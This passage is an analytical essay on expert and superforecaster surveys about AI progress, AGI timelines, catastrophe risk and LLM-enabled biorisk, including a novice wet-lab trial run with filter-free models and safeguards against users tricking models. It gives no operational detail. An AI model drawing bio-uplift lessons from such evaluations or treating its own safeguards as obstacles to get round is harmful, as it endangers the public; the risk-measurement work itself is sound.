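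The reasons panelists gave in 2025 suggest which of them had most cause to revise their estimates. Those who expected a large impact often argued that AI would help to improve AI, and that people were adopting it much faster than earlier technologies. Some who expected a smaller impact saw current AI as an extension of the internet, a view they might well change after seeing what newer systems can do. Others in this group pointed to bottlenecks such as energy, chips and slow-moving institutions, or noted that computers took about 25 years to change daily life. Better AI models alone give these panelists little reason to revise their estimates.

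A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a worse outcome. The question covers the size of AI's impact, so a panelist who became more hopeful about medicine could have raised their answer as much as one who became more afraid of catastrophe.

### A date for general AI

The eighth wave also included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists gave the probability that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year they would expect that agreement, if it comes.

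The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Quoting 2050 without the assumption makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Someone with these median views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts the 62.5% level in the late 2050s.

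The AI Impacts respondents of December 2024 gave an earlier date, 2042, for HLMI, although that milestone also includes physical tasks. The different groups of experts may explain some of the gap. The LEAP date also depends on when panelists agree that AGI has arrived, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the others will argue about it for a decade should answer 2050. Because this was the first time LEAP asked the question, the answers can't show whether the expected date is moving earlier.

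### Benchmarks ahead of the forecasts

Some of the panel's short-term forecasts can already be checked. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

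However, the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast for 2026 was about two problems. An error of three problems is weak evidence by itself, but it matches the underestimates in the 2022 tournament.

In another example, from the eighth wave, panelists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. METR's best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research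 Institute. Most of the increase that the median expert predicted had happened with more than seven months of the year left.

The longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, so reaching eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean doubling roughly every two years. In 2025, one panelist wrote that METR's results implied growth of four to ten times a year, and Murphy and colleagues think the true rate is probably in that range. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours during 2027. The median expert therefore seems either to have expected a sharp slowdown or not to have worked out what the trend implied.

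### Risk in slow and rapid scenarios

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the harm AI might do. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much less worried than AI experts about extinction, but they are slightly more worried than LEAP's experts about harm on this smaller scale. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

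The institute also asked about a global catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Panelists gave one forecast assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best of them at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a tenth wave, in June and July, that applied the same design to AI's benefits.

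| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

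The gap between the columns measures how much panelists think faster progress should change their forecasts. For catastrophe by 2100, the forecasts differ by a factor of five, or 1.7 in log-odds. That is more than twice the log-odds increase from 5% to 10% in the AI Impacts surveys. For catastrophe by 2030, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than twelve.

Panelists expected the world average for life satisfaction, 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, to stay nearly flat whatever happens with AI. They were evidently willing to say that the pace of progress makes little difference to an outcome. This suggests that they did not give higher figures for "rapid" on other questions simply because they saw the two scenarios side by side.

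In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe of this size would happen. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

Nearly all of the additional risk seems to come from AI itself. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of their total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. Subtracting AI's 10% from the 15% for rapid progress also leaves 5%. This calculation is only approximate because it mixes medians from different questions, but it suggests that experts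 do not expect rapid AI progress to make pandemics, wars and other disasters much more or less likely overall, apart from those caused by AI.

These forecasts can't be compared directly with the tournament's. In 2022 the tournament's median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's median expert gave only 10%, even assuming rapid progress. The most likely reason is that LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI experts became less worried.

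The factor of five also overstates how far a typical panelist should move on learning that progress is rapid. Before learning it, they already give that scenario some weight. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 4% = 5.5%

Confirmation of rapid progress would raise this to 10%, which is less than double. The same calculation for the real panel would require knowing how likely its members think each scenario is. The institute asked about the scenarios in its first wave, but not in a way that gives a clear answer.

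### The dispute over the three scenarios

Respondents to the first-wave question read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match. On average, experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. Superforecasters answered 14% for rapid progress, and the public answered 26%. The original version of the white paper reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

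Within days of the white paper's publication in November 2025, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even its slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress had no option to say so. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" also covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that scenario. He agreed that the paper should have included the "best matching" qualification when it reported the results.

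A more serious objection was that the 23% isn't a probability. Panelists had predicted a share of votes, and a candidate whom a forecaster expects to win 55% of the vote may have a much better than 55% chance of winning the election. If *q* is someone's probability of rapid progress, *s*₁ the share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *s*₀ the share if it doesn't, then the share they should expect on average is

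*q* × *s*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *s*₀

Very different beliefs about AI can produce an answer of 23%.

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it is not | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Unless a panelist expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, their answers to the two questions should match only by coincidence. Expecting such a panel would be odd, since panelists in 2025 disagreed even about what AI could already do. One superforecaster on the panel said on the forum that he had misread the question, and others may have done the same, because the scenario descriptions run to several pages.

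The institute accepted the criticism and by early December had corrected both the paper and its forum announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers still defended the question, because they can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions, whereas nobody can objectively score a forecast of whether progress was "rapid". They also argued that the error did not affect the paper's main findings, each of which rests on several questions. One critic suggested asking panelists for their own probability as well as their prediction of the vote, which would keep the scoring and remove the ambiguity.

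The confusion over votes and probabilities does not affect the ninth wave's risk forecasts, because panelists made them assuming that each scenario would happen. The objection that even the "slow" scenario includes considerable progress still applies, so the fivefold difference compares a world where AI keeps improving with one where it improves much faster. The panel gave no separate forecast for a world where AI stalls at its 2025 level.

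## Biosecurity experts after an expected capability arrived early

LEAP's panelists said how much rapid AI progress would raise their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but their scenarios run to 2030, so nobody can check yet whether they will raise them that much. In biosecurity, AI has already met a condition of this kind. In early 2025, a group of experts estimated that a human-caused epidemic would be five times as likely if AI could match top virologists on a particular test. About two months after the survey closed, researchers reported that AI systems were outscoring virologists on that test.

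### The estimates and their conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* in July 2025. It surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the study between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two.

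Participants estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated it under thirteen assumptions about what large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, could do by early 2026.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
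| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models closed, so that nobody could download them and remove the protections, and would stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help. The law would also require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures removed nearly all of the added risk in the experts' estimates.

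The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.6 in log-odds, close to the difference between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios for catastrophe by 2100. The experts gave a slightly higher estimate for a high score on the test than for a world where half of non-experts can make influenza. This is strange, because answering questions about experiments is a much smaller achievement than getting ordinary people through them. The experts seem to have taken a high score as a sign that AI would also give substantial practical help.

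### A threshold that AI reached years early

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. The study's condition was that an AI system match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030.

While they were answering, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, was already giving the test to AI systems. It reported in April 2025 that the best system outscored virologists with doctorates. SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute then found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on questions that need long written answers.

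Someone who held both median views should have moved most of the way from 0.3% to 1.5% on learning that AI had passed the test. Their 0.3% already had to include the possibility that AI would pass in time. They can't have given that possibility more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%, which would leave no risk for the case where AI failed.

TIME reported the result under a headline saying that experts predicted today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The headline combined the experts' forecast of the risk if AI passed a test with a result they had not seen. Nobody had yet asked them for a new estimate after AI passed.

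### Estimates from after the test result

The institute told the magazine that it planned to survey the same experts again, to see whether their estimates had risen as the experts had said they would. It doesn't appear to have published any results from a second survey. The 2025 study therefore shows how strongly experts linked the test to the risk of an epidemic, but not whether they later raised their estimates.

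*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, is the nearest substitute. From August 2025 the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a laboratory trial then under way. It also asked them for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage.

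The second group's median was 0.3%, the same as the first group's estimate before anyone knew the test result. If the second group had thought like the first, its median should have been near 1.5%, or slightly higher because the question also counted outbreaks that were costly but less deadly. Three quarters of the 77 respondents gave 1% or less.

The institute recruited these people to forecast the trial, so we can't tell from their answers whether any particular expert failed to make a revision they had announced. The exact match is also partly luck. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and in a sample of 77 the median could easily have been somewhat higher or lower. Some respondents may not have known about the test result, or may have thought that companies' safeguards were already working. But only part of the first study's safeguard package existed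 in 2025. American law, for example, did not require DNA companies to screen orders.

Even with these reservations, a fivefold rise among experts in general would be hard to reconcile with the second survey.

### A trial with novices

The experts had apparently inferred from the test that AI that does well on virology questions helps beginners do the laboratory work, and the trial tested this directly. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction.

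They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading LLMs, including o3, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The LLMs ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

| | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
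| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Forecast by the median respondent | 27% | 12% |
| Forecast by the median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| Forecast by the median virologist | 40% | 30% |

The LLM group did slightly worse on the main measure, but with only nine successes in total, the difference means little. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner.

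So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a substantial relative benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at the internet group's success rate.

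The trial is more informative in percentage points. A standard interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points worse with LLMs to 7 points better. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which converts capability tests into risk estimates, considers a 10-point gain in the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza. If a study of operational risk also found significant effects, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The trial's interval excludes a 10-point gain on the core tasks, which were simpler than a complete synthesis.

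LLMs did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A model pooling all five tasks in the trial suggests LLMs make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues fitted this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

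They offer several reasons why a model that beats virologists on a test might help a beginner so little. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. The LLMs often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use. Some of the skill is also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

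Between the second and eighth weeks, participants using LLMs came to think the models helped less, while participants without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Biosecurity experts who judge AI from its test scores are in much the same position as the participants without LLMs.

### Revisions after the trial

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having learned the trial's result. This time the institute could see how each forecaster's estimate had changed. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

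That fall is 0.4 in log-odds, about a quarter as large as the announced fivefold rise and in the opposite direction. It may also be smaller than it looks. Parry and colleagues give the first survey's median for all 77 people as 0.3% in their main text, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2%, and that the median was 0.3% only among the 65 who came back. If the footnote is right, losing 12 respondents changed the median as much as the trial result did.

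The forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk for different possible results of a repeat trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the LLM group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the first study's experts gave if half of non-experts could make influenza. The forecasters and the experts therefore roughly agreed about how practical ability would affect the risk. The experts' 1.5% estimate for a test score looks too high by comparison, since o3 matched the top virologists on the test but only about one in twenty novices with access to it finished the core tasks.

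These answers don't fit the second group's earlier ones very well, though. Before the result came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When asked to assume that 25% would succeed, the group more than doubled its risk estimate. Part of the difference makes sense, because they had expected 12% to succeed without LLMs, which leaves less for AI to add. But a question that states a condition also draws attention to it, and people may report a larger revision than they would make if they read the same fact in the news. If so, the fivefold figure was probably never a good prediction of what the first group would do.

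### Reasons to keep the old estimate

An expert who said 1.5% in early 2025 and still says 0.3% isn't necessarily inconsistent. The 1.5% was what the expert expected to say after learning that AI had passed the test and nothing else relevant. By 2026 the expert also knew about the trial.

Suppose she thought the risk would be 1.8% if AI gave novices real practical help and 0.3% if it didn't. Suppose she also thought that an AI able to match top virologists would be 80% likely to give such help. Her estimate on the assumption of a pass would then be

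0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.5%

If the trial lowered the 80% to 10%, her estimate would fall to 0.45%, even though AI had done what the question described. She would still consider practical help just as dangerous, but she would no longer treat the test as a good sign of such help.

When AI passed the test might also matter. An expert who didn't expect a pass until after 2030 probably imagined that AI would be far more capable in general by then. When AI passed in 2025, the expert could conclude that AI was progressing faster than expected, or that the test was easier for AI than expected. The second conclusion gives much less reason to worry.

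This defence does not fit the timing, however, because the people who gave a median of 0.3% from August 2025 onwards could not yet know that the trial would find no significant difference. They expected LLMs to more than double the success rate, so their estimates at that point were not kept low by evidence that AI had failed to help.

The trial also leaves good reasons to raise the estimate somewhat. One of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their risk estimates, but warns that such trials may understate what AI can do in the real world. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to one. It is unclear whether this held them back, since people who used LLMs more did no better at growing cells. Developers can also take months to build tools that make a new model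 more useful. And the trial tested only novices doing established laboratory work, so it provides little evidence on whether AI could help a team of experts design something new.

More importantly, the forecasts are for 2028, while the trial used models from mid-2025. Since AI passed the test at least five years earlier than most experts expected, it will probably be more capable in 2028 than they assumed, even if the first models to pass were of little use to beginners.

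The forecasters in the second survey expected slow progress. They predicted that 7% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's test scores, but they overestimated AI in this trial, so their record doesn't show whether these predictions are likely to be too high or too low. METR recommends running such trials about every six months; the first cost $1.9 million. Results from a repeat with 2026 models would be a better reason to revise the 0.3% estimate than another high score on a written test.

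## How far estimates have moved from one survey to the next

The biosecurity forecasters lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2% in three months. AI Impacts' respondents moved the HLMI date 19 years earlier, but over eight years and with a different sample each time. Anyone predicting the next survey needs to see changes like these together, because they give a base rate for how often and how far estimates have moved between past surveys.

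### The revisions so far

In the table, "new sample" marks a repeated cross-section and "same people" a panel.

| Estimate and waves | Months apart | Respondents | Change | In log-odds | Per year | More than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI date, 2016–2022 | about 72 | New sample | 1 year earlier | – | 0.2 years | No |
| HLMI date, 2022–2023 | 14 | New sample | 13 years earlier | – | 11 years | Yes |
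| HLMI date, 2023–2024 | 14 | New sample | 5 years earlier | – | 4 years | Probably |
| HLMI date, 2016–2019 | about 36 | Same 49 people | 14 years later | – | 5 years | No |
| Full automation date, 2016–2022 | about 72 | New sample | 28 years later | – | 5 years | Unclear |
| Full automation date, 2022–2023 | 14 | New sample | 48 years earlier | – | 41 years | Yes |
| Full automation date, 2023–2024 | 14 | New sample | 18 years earlier | – | 15 years | Unclear |
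| Outcome question, 2016–2022 | about 72 | New sample | Median 0, mean +5 points | 0, +0.50 | 0, +0.8 points | Median no, mean yes |
| Outcome question, 2022–2023 | 14 | New sample | Median 0, mean −5 points | 0, −0.50 | 0, −4.3 points | Median no, mean yes |
| Extinction question, 2022–2023 | 14 | New sample | Median 0, mean +0.5 points | 0, +0.04 | 0, +0.4 points | No |
| Extinction question, 2023–2024 | 14 | New sample | Median +5, mean +2.1 points | +0.75, +0.15 | +4.3, +1.8 points | Median yes, mean borderline |
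| AI's impact by 2040, LEAP experts, 2025–2026 | 9 | Same people | +0.20 levels | – | +0.27 levels | Yes |
| AI's impact by 2040, LEAP superforecasters, 2025–2026 | 9 | Same people | +0.39 levels | – | +0.52 levels | Probably |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, skeptics, 2023 | about 2 | Same 11 people | Median +0.02 points | +0.18 | – | No |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, concerned group, 2023 | about 2 | Same 11 people | Median −5 points | −0.29 | – | Yes |
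| Human-caused outbreak in 2028, asked in 2025 | 3 | Same 65 people | Median −0.1 points | −0.41 | – | Yes |
| AI extinction, Harvard audience, 2026 | 1 hour | Same 89 people | Mean +6.4 points | +0.26 | – | Yes |

The last four rows have no yearly rate because the participants had just heard an argument or a result meant to inform them. People don't hear a new one every hour or every three months, so scaling the change up to a year would be misleading.

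Grace and colleagues tested the date changes between 2022 and 2023 themselves. Most of the other conclusions about changes are based on rough calculations from sample sizes. For the small panels, the calculations use the number of people who raised their estimates and the number who lowered them. Among the biosecurity forecasters, 26 lowered their estimates and nine raised them. A split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

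The five-year move in the HLMI date is harder to judge. The 2024 forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The 2023 forecast gave it a 41% to 48% chance by that year, according to Adamczewski's rerun, so the average probability rose by 2 to 9 percentage points. If AI Impacts gave the HLMI question to the same share of respondents as before, the margin of error is at most 4 points, so the change is probably real.

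Judging the change in the extinction median requires a breakdown by question version. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 47% of the people who got the general version put the probability of extinction at 10% or more. If about 40 more of the 1,321 had done so, the median would have risen from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions, the share giving at least 10% rose from just under 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. That rise of a little over 4 points exceeds the 3.2-point margin of error, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it, though a change in who chose to reply still could.

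The only figures in the table that didn't change are medians of probabilities. Every date and mean changed, though some changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

### Yearly rates

Yearly rates make gaps of different lengths comparable, but they also wrongly suggest that estimates moved steadily. The HLMI date moved earlier by 0.2 years per year up to 2022, then by 11 years per year over the next gap and 4 over the one after that. The average over the whole period is a little over two years per year, which doesn't match the rate in any of the three gaps. The surveys also don't show when within a gap people changed their minds. If most of the 13-year revision came in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the date moved extremely fast in those weeks and hardly at all during the rest of the gap.

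A rate of 11 years per year also can't last. Had it continued after October 2023, the forecast date would have met the present by late 2025. It makes more sense to ask by what percentage the remaining wait shrinks each year:

yearly shrinkage = 1 − (new wait / old wait)^(12 / months between waves)

The estimated wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 37, then 24, then 18. It shrank by 3% a year between the first two surveys, 31% a year between the next two and 22% a year between the last two. If AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2026, a shrinkage of 3% a year since the last wave would give a date of about 2043, while 22% would give 2037 and 31% would give 2035. A forecaster who thinks the years since ChatGPT are the better guide would expect a date in the mid-2030s.

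Yearly rates are a poor way to project the median estimate of extinction risk. At 4.3 points a year, the median would reach 18.6% in December 2026, a number hardly any respondent would write. The mean can move gradually, and at its latest rate it would reach about 22% by then.

Different opinions also moved in different years. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, by Grace and colleagues' figures. Over those six years the HLMI date moved by one year and the median on the outcome question stayed at 5%. After 2022, support for safety research rose only slightly, to 70% in 2023 and, as Portfolio reports, 72% in 2024, while the HLMI date moved 18 years. Whether researchers appear to have changed their minds before or after 2022 therefore depends on which of these two questions is followed.

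Although worry about extinction rose, worry about some other risks fell slightly. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of respondents who saw AI-generated false information as a substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share who saw large-scale manipulation of public opinion that way fell from 79% to 77%.

### Revisions and gains in capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how much change respondents should have had to react to. The research organization Epoch AI calculates it by combining the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.7 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) and 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Because the scale has no natural zero, scores can be compared by their differences but not their ratios.

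GPT-4 was still the leading model in October 2023, so the index rose by about 17 points between the last two AI Impacts waves. It has risen another 24 points since. The newest AI Impacts answers therefore predate almost all of the gain since o1 and nearly 60% of the gain since GPT-4.

One crude way to update the estimates is to assume that they shift in proportion to progress on the index, so that 24 points of progress would produce about 1.4 times the revision that 17 points did.

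| Estimate | December 2024 | Projected to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI date | 2042 | 2035 |
| Extinction mean, scaled in percentage points | 18.3% | 21% |
| Extinction mean, scaled in log-odds | 18.3% | 22% |
| Extinction median, scaled in percentage points | 10% | 17% |
| Extinction median, scaled in log-odds | 10% | 25% |

The projection gives plausible values for the HLMI date and the mean. The projected median could be 17% or 25% depending on the scale, because the projection treats a jump between two round numbers as a steady change.

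All of these projections rest on the change between one pair of consecutive surveys, and the previous change gives little reason to expect a fixed relationship between timelines and risk estimates. From 2022 to 2023, the estimated HLMI date moved 13 years closer, but the mean on the outcome question fell by 5 points. From 2023 to 2024, the date moved closer again, but the mean on the extinction question rose. Respondents seem to take progress as evidence that HLMI is coming sooner, but whether they also take it as evidence of danger has varied.

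Progress should also change people's estimates only to the extent that it exceeds what they already expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, since things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the finding favors his own view, but he reports that his forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low.

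If the researchers in AI Impacts' pool were surprised in the same way, their next HLMI date should be earlier than 2042. The LEAP experts' upward revision fits this, and it came after the latest AI Impacts survey. But the revision concerns good effects as well as bad ones, so it is only weak evidence of whether estimates of extinction risk will rise or fall.

### Forecasting the next median

The general extinction question has been through two transitions, and its median changed in one of them. Let *q* be the share of transitions in which the median changes in the long run. A forecaster with no idea what *q* is might start from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *k* changes in *n* transitions, Bayes' rule then gives

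chance that the next median differs = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With one change in two transitions, the formula gives 2/4, or 50%. The probability density for *q* is now proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which puts a 95% probability on *q* being between about 9% and 91%, so the median might change in anything from one wave in eleven to ten in eleven. The formula also gives 50% with no data, so the two transitions have made extreme values of *q* less likely without changing the forecast.

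The length of the gap should change the answer. Both transitions took about 14 months, and a wave in December 2026 would come 24 months after the last one. Write *a* for the length of the gap divided by 14 months. If every 14 months bring the same chance of a change, the median stays put throughout the gap with probability (1 − *q*)^*a*. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about *q* gives

chance of a change = 1 − 6 / ( (*a* + 2)(*a* + 3) )

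At a constant rate, the chance that a median changes between surveys is 50% over 14 months, 66% over 24 months and 90% over 72 months. The outcome question had the same median after about 72 months, so either that result had a one-in-ten chance or the constant rate is wrong for that question. A median can also move and return between two surveys, which would look like no change.

For dates, it's more useful to ask whether the figure will move by at least five years. Asking whether it will change at all is nearly pointless, because AI Impacts calculates dates from an average that can land on any year, and the HLMI date has moved every time. It moved by at least five years in two of three transitions, so the same formula gives 3/5, or 60%, before any adjustment for a longer gap.

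The biggest adjustment comes from the median's current position. The pooled 2024 median for the extinction question is 10%, but only 51% of answers were at or above 10%, while 49% were below it. If the next survey gets the same number of answers, the chance that the pooled median drops below 10% depends on how researchers' opinions shift.

| Change in the share who would give at least 10% | Expected share in the next wave | Chance that the median falls below 10% |
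|---|---|---|
| Down 4 points | 47% | 95% |
| None | 51% | 29% |
| Up 4 points | 55% | Under 1% |

Even if opinions have not changed, there is a 29% chance that the median would drop, most likely back to 5%. If researchers have become more worried, the median will probably stay at 10%, because it would rise only if more than half of the respondents gave a number above 10%. In 2024 only 26% gave 25% or more, and since 10% is such a popular answer, the share above 10% was probably well short of half.

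Suppose a forecaster gives the three rows of the table probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, because they expect the progress since 2024 to have worried people. The chance of a drop is then

0.2 × 95% + 0.3 × 29% + 0.5 × 0.3% ≈ 28%

Adding a few percentage points for the chance that the median jumps to 15% or 20% brings the total chance of a different median to about a third, half of what the formula gave for the same gap. The weights are only an illustration, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on them much. Even if worry rises moderately, the median will probably stay at 10%.

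### Why the record is a weak guide

The table at the start of this section has 17 rows but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. AI Impacts has run four surveys, so there are only three intervals between them. The four rows for 2022–2023 come from the same two samples, and all four follow the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Pooling questions gives more transitions to count. The medians of the outcome question and the general extinction question have gone through four transitions in total, with one change. The formula then gives 2/6, or 33%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 72%. This interval is narrower than the one from two transitions, but it understates the uncertainty because two of the four transitions cover the same 14 months and largely the same people.

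Rewording is a minor concern within AI Impacts' own series, but it matters more when surveys by other groups are added. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar outcome question in 2019, with slightly different wording, and the median was 2%. Without that survey, the outcome median has had two transitions and no changes, and the formula gives a 25% chance of a change next time. With it, the medians are 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%, which is two changes in three transitions, and the chance rises to 60%.

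The unequal gaps between surveys add to the problem. The six years from 2016 to 2022 count as one transition, as do the 14 months that followed. Annual surveys would have divided those six years into six transitions, and the median might have moved in several of them or in none.

The share of respondents who give a probability of at least 10% would track changes better than the median, because it can move by as little as one percentage point. Published figures allow two comparisons between AI Impacts surveys. On the outcome question, the share fell by 10 points from 2022 to 2023, while the median stayed the same. On the extinction question, the share rose by about 4 points from 2023 to 2024, and the median changed too. Both changes in the share were larger than the margin of error.

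## What an unchanged probability implies about the evidence

Past surveys show how far estimates usually move, but not how far they should have moved. Judging that requires knowing how a rational forecaster updates an estimate as evidence comes in.

Suppose a forecaster is about to learn the result of a test on a new AI system. Write P(*e*) for the probability she gives to each possible result *e*, and P(catastrophe | *e*) for what her estimate would become after that result. By the law of total probability, her estimate today is the average of these future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

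*p* = Σ P(*e*) × P(catastrophe | *e*)

If an expert thinks her estimate will on average be higher next year, she already has a reason to raise it now. Her expected revision is therefore zero.

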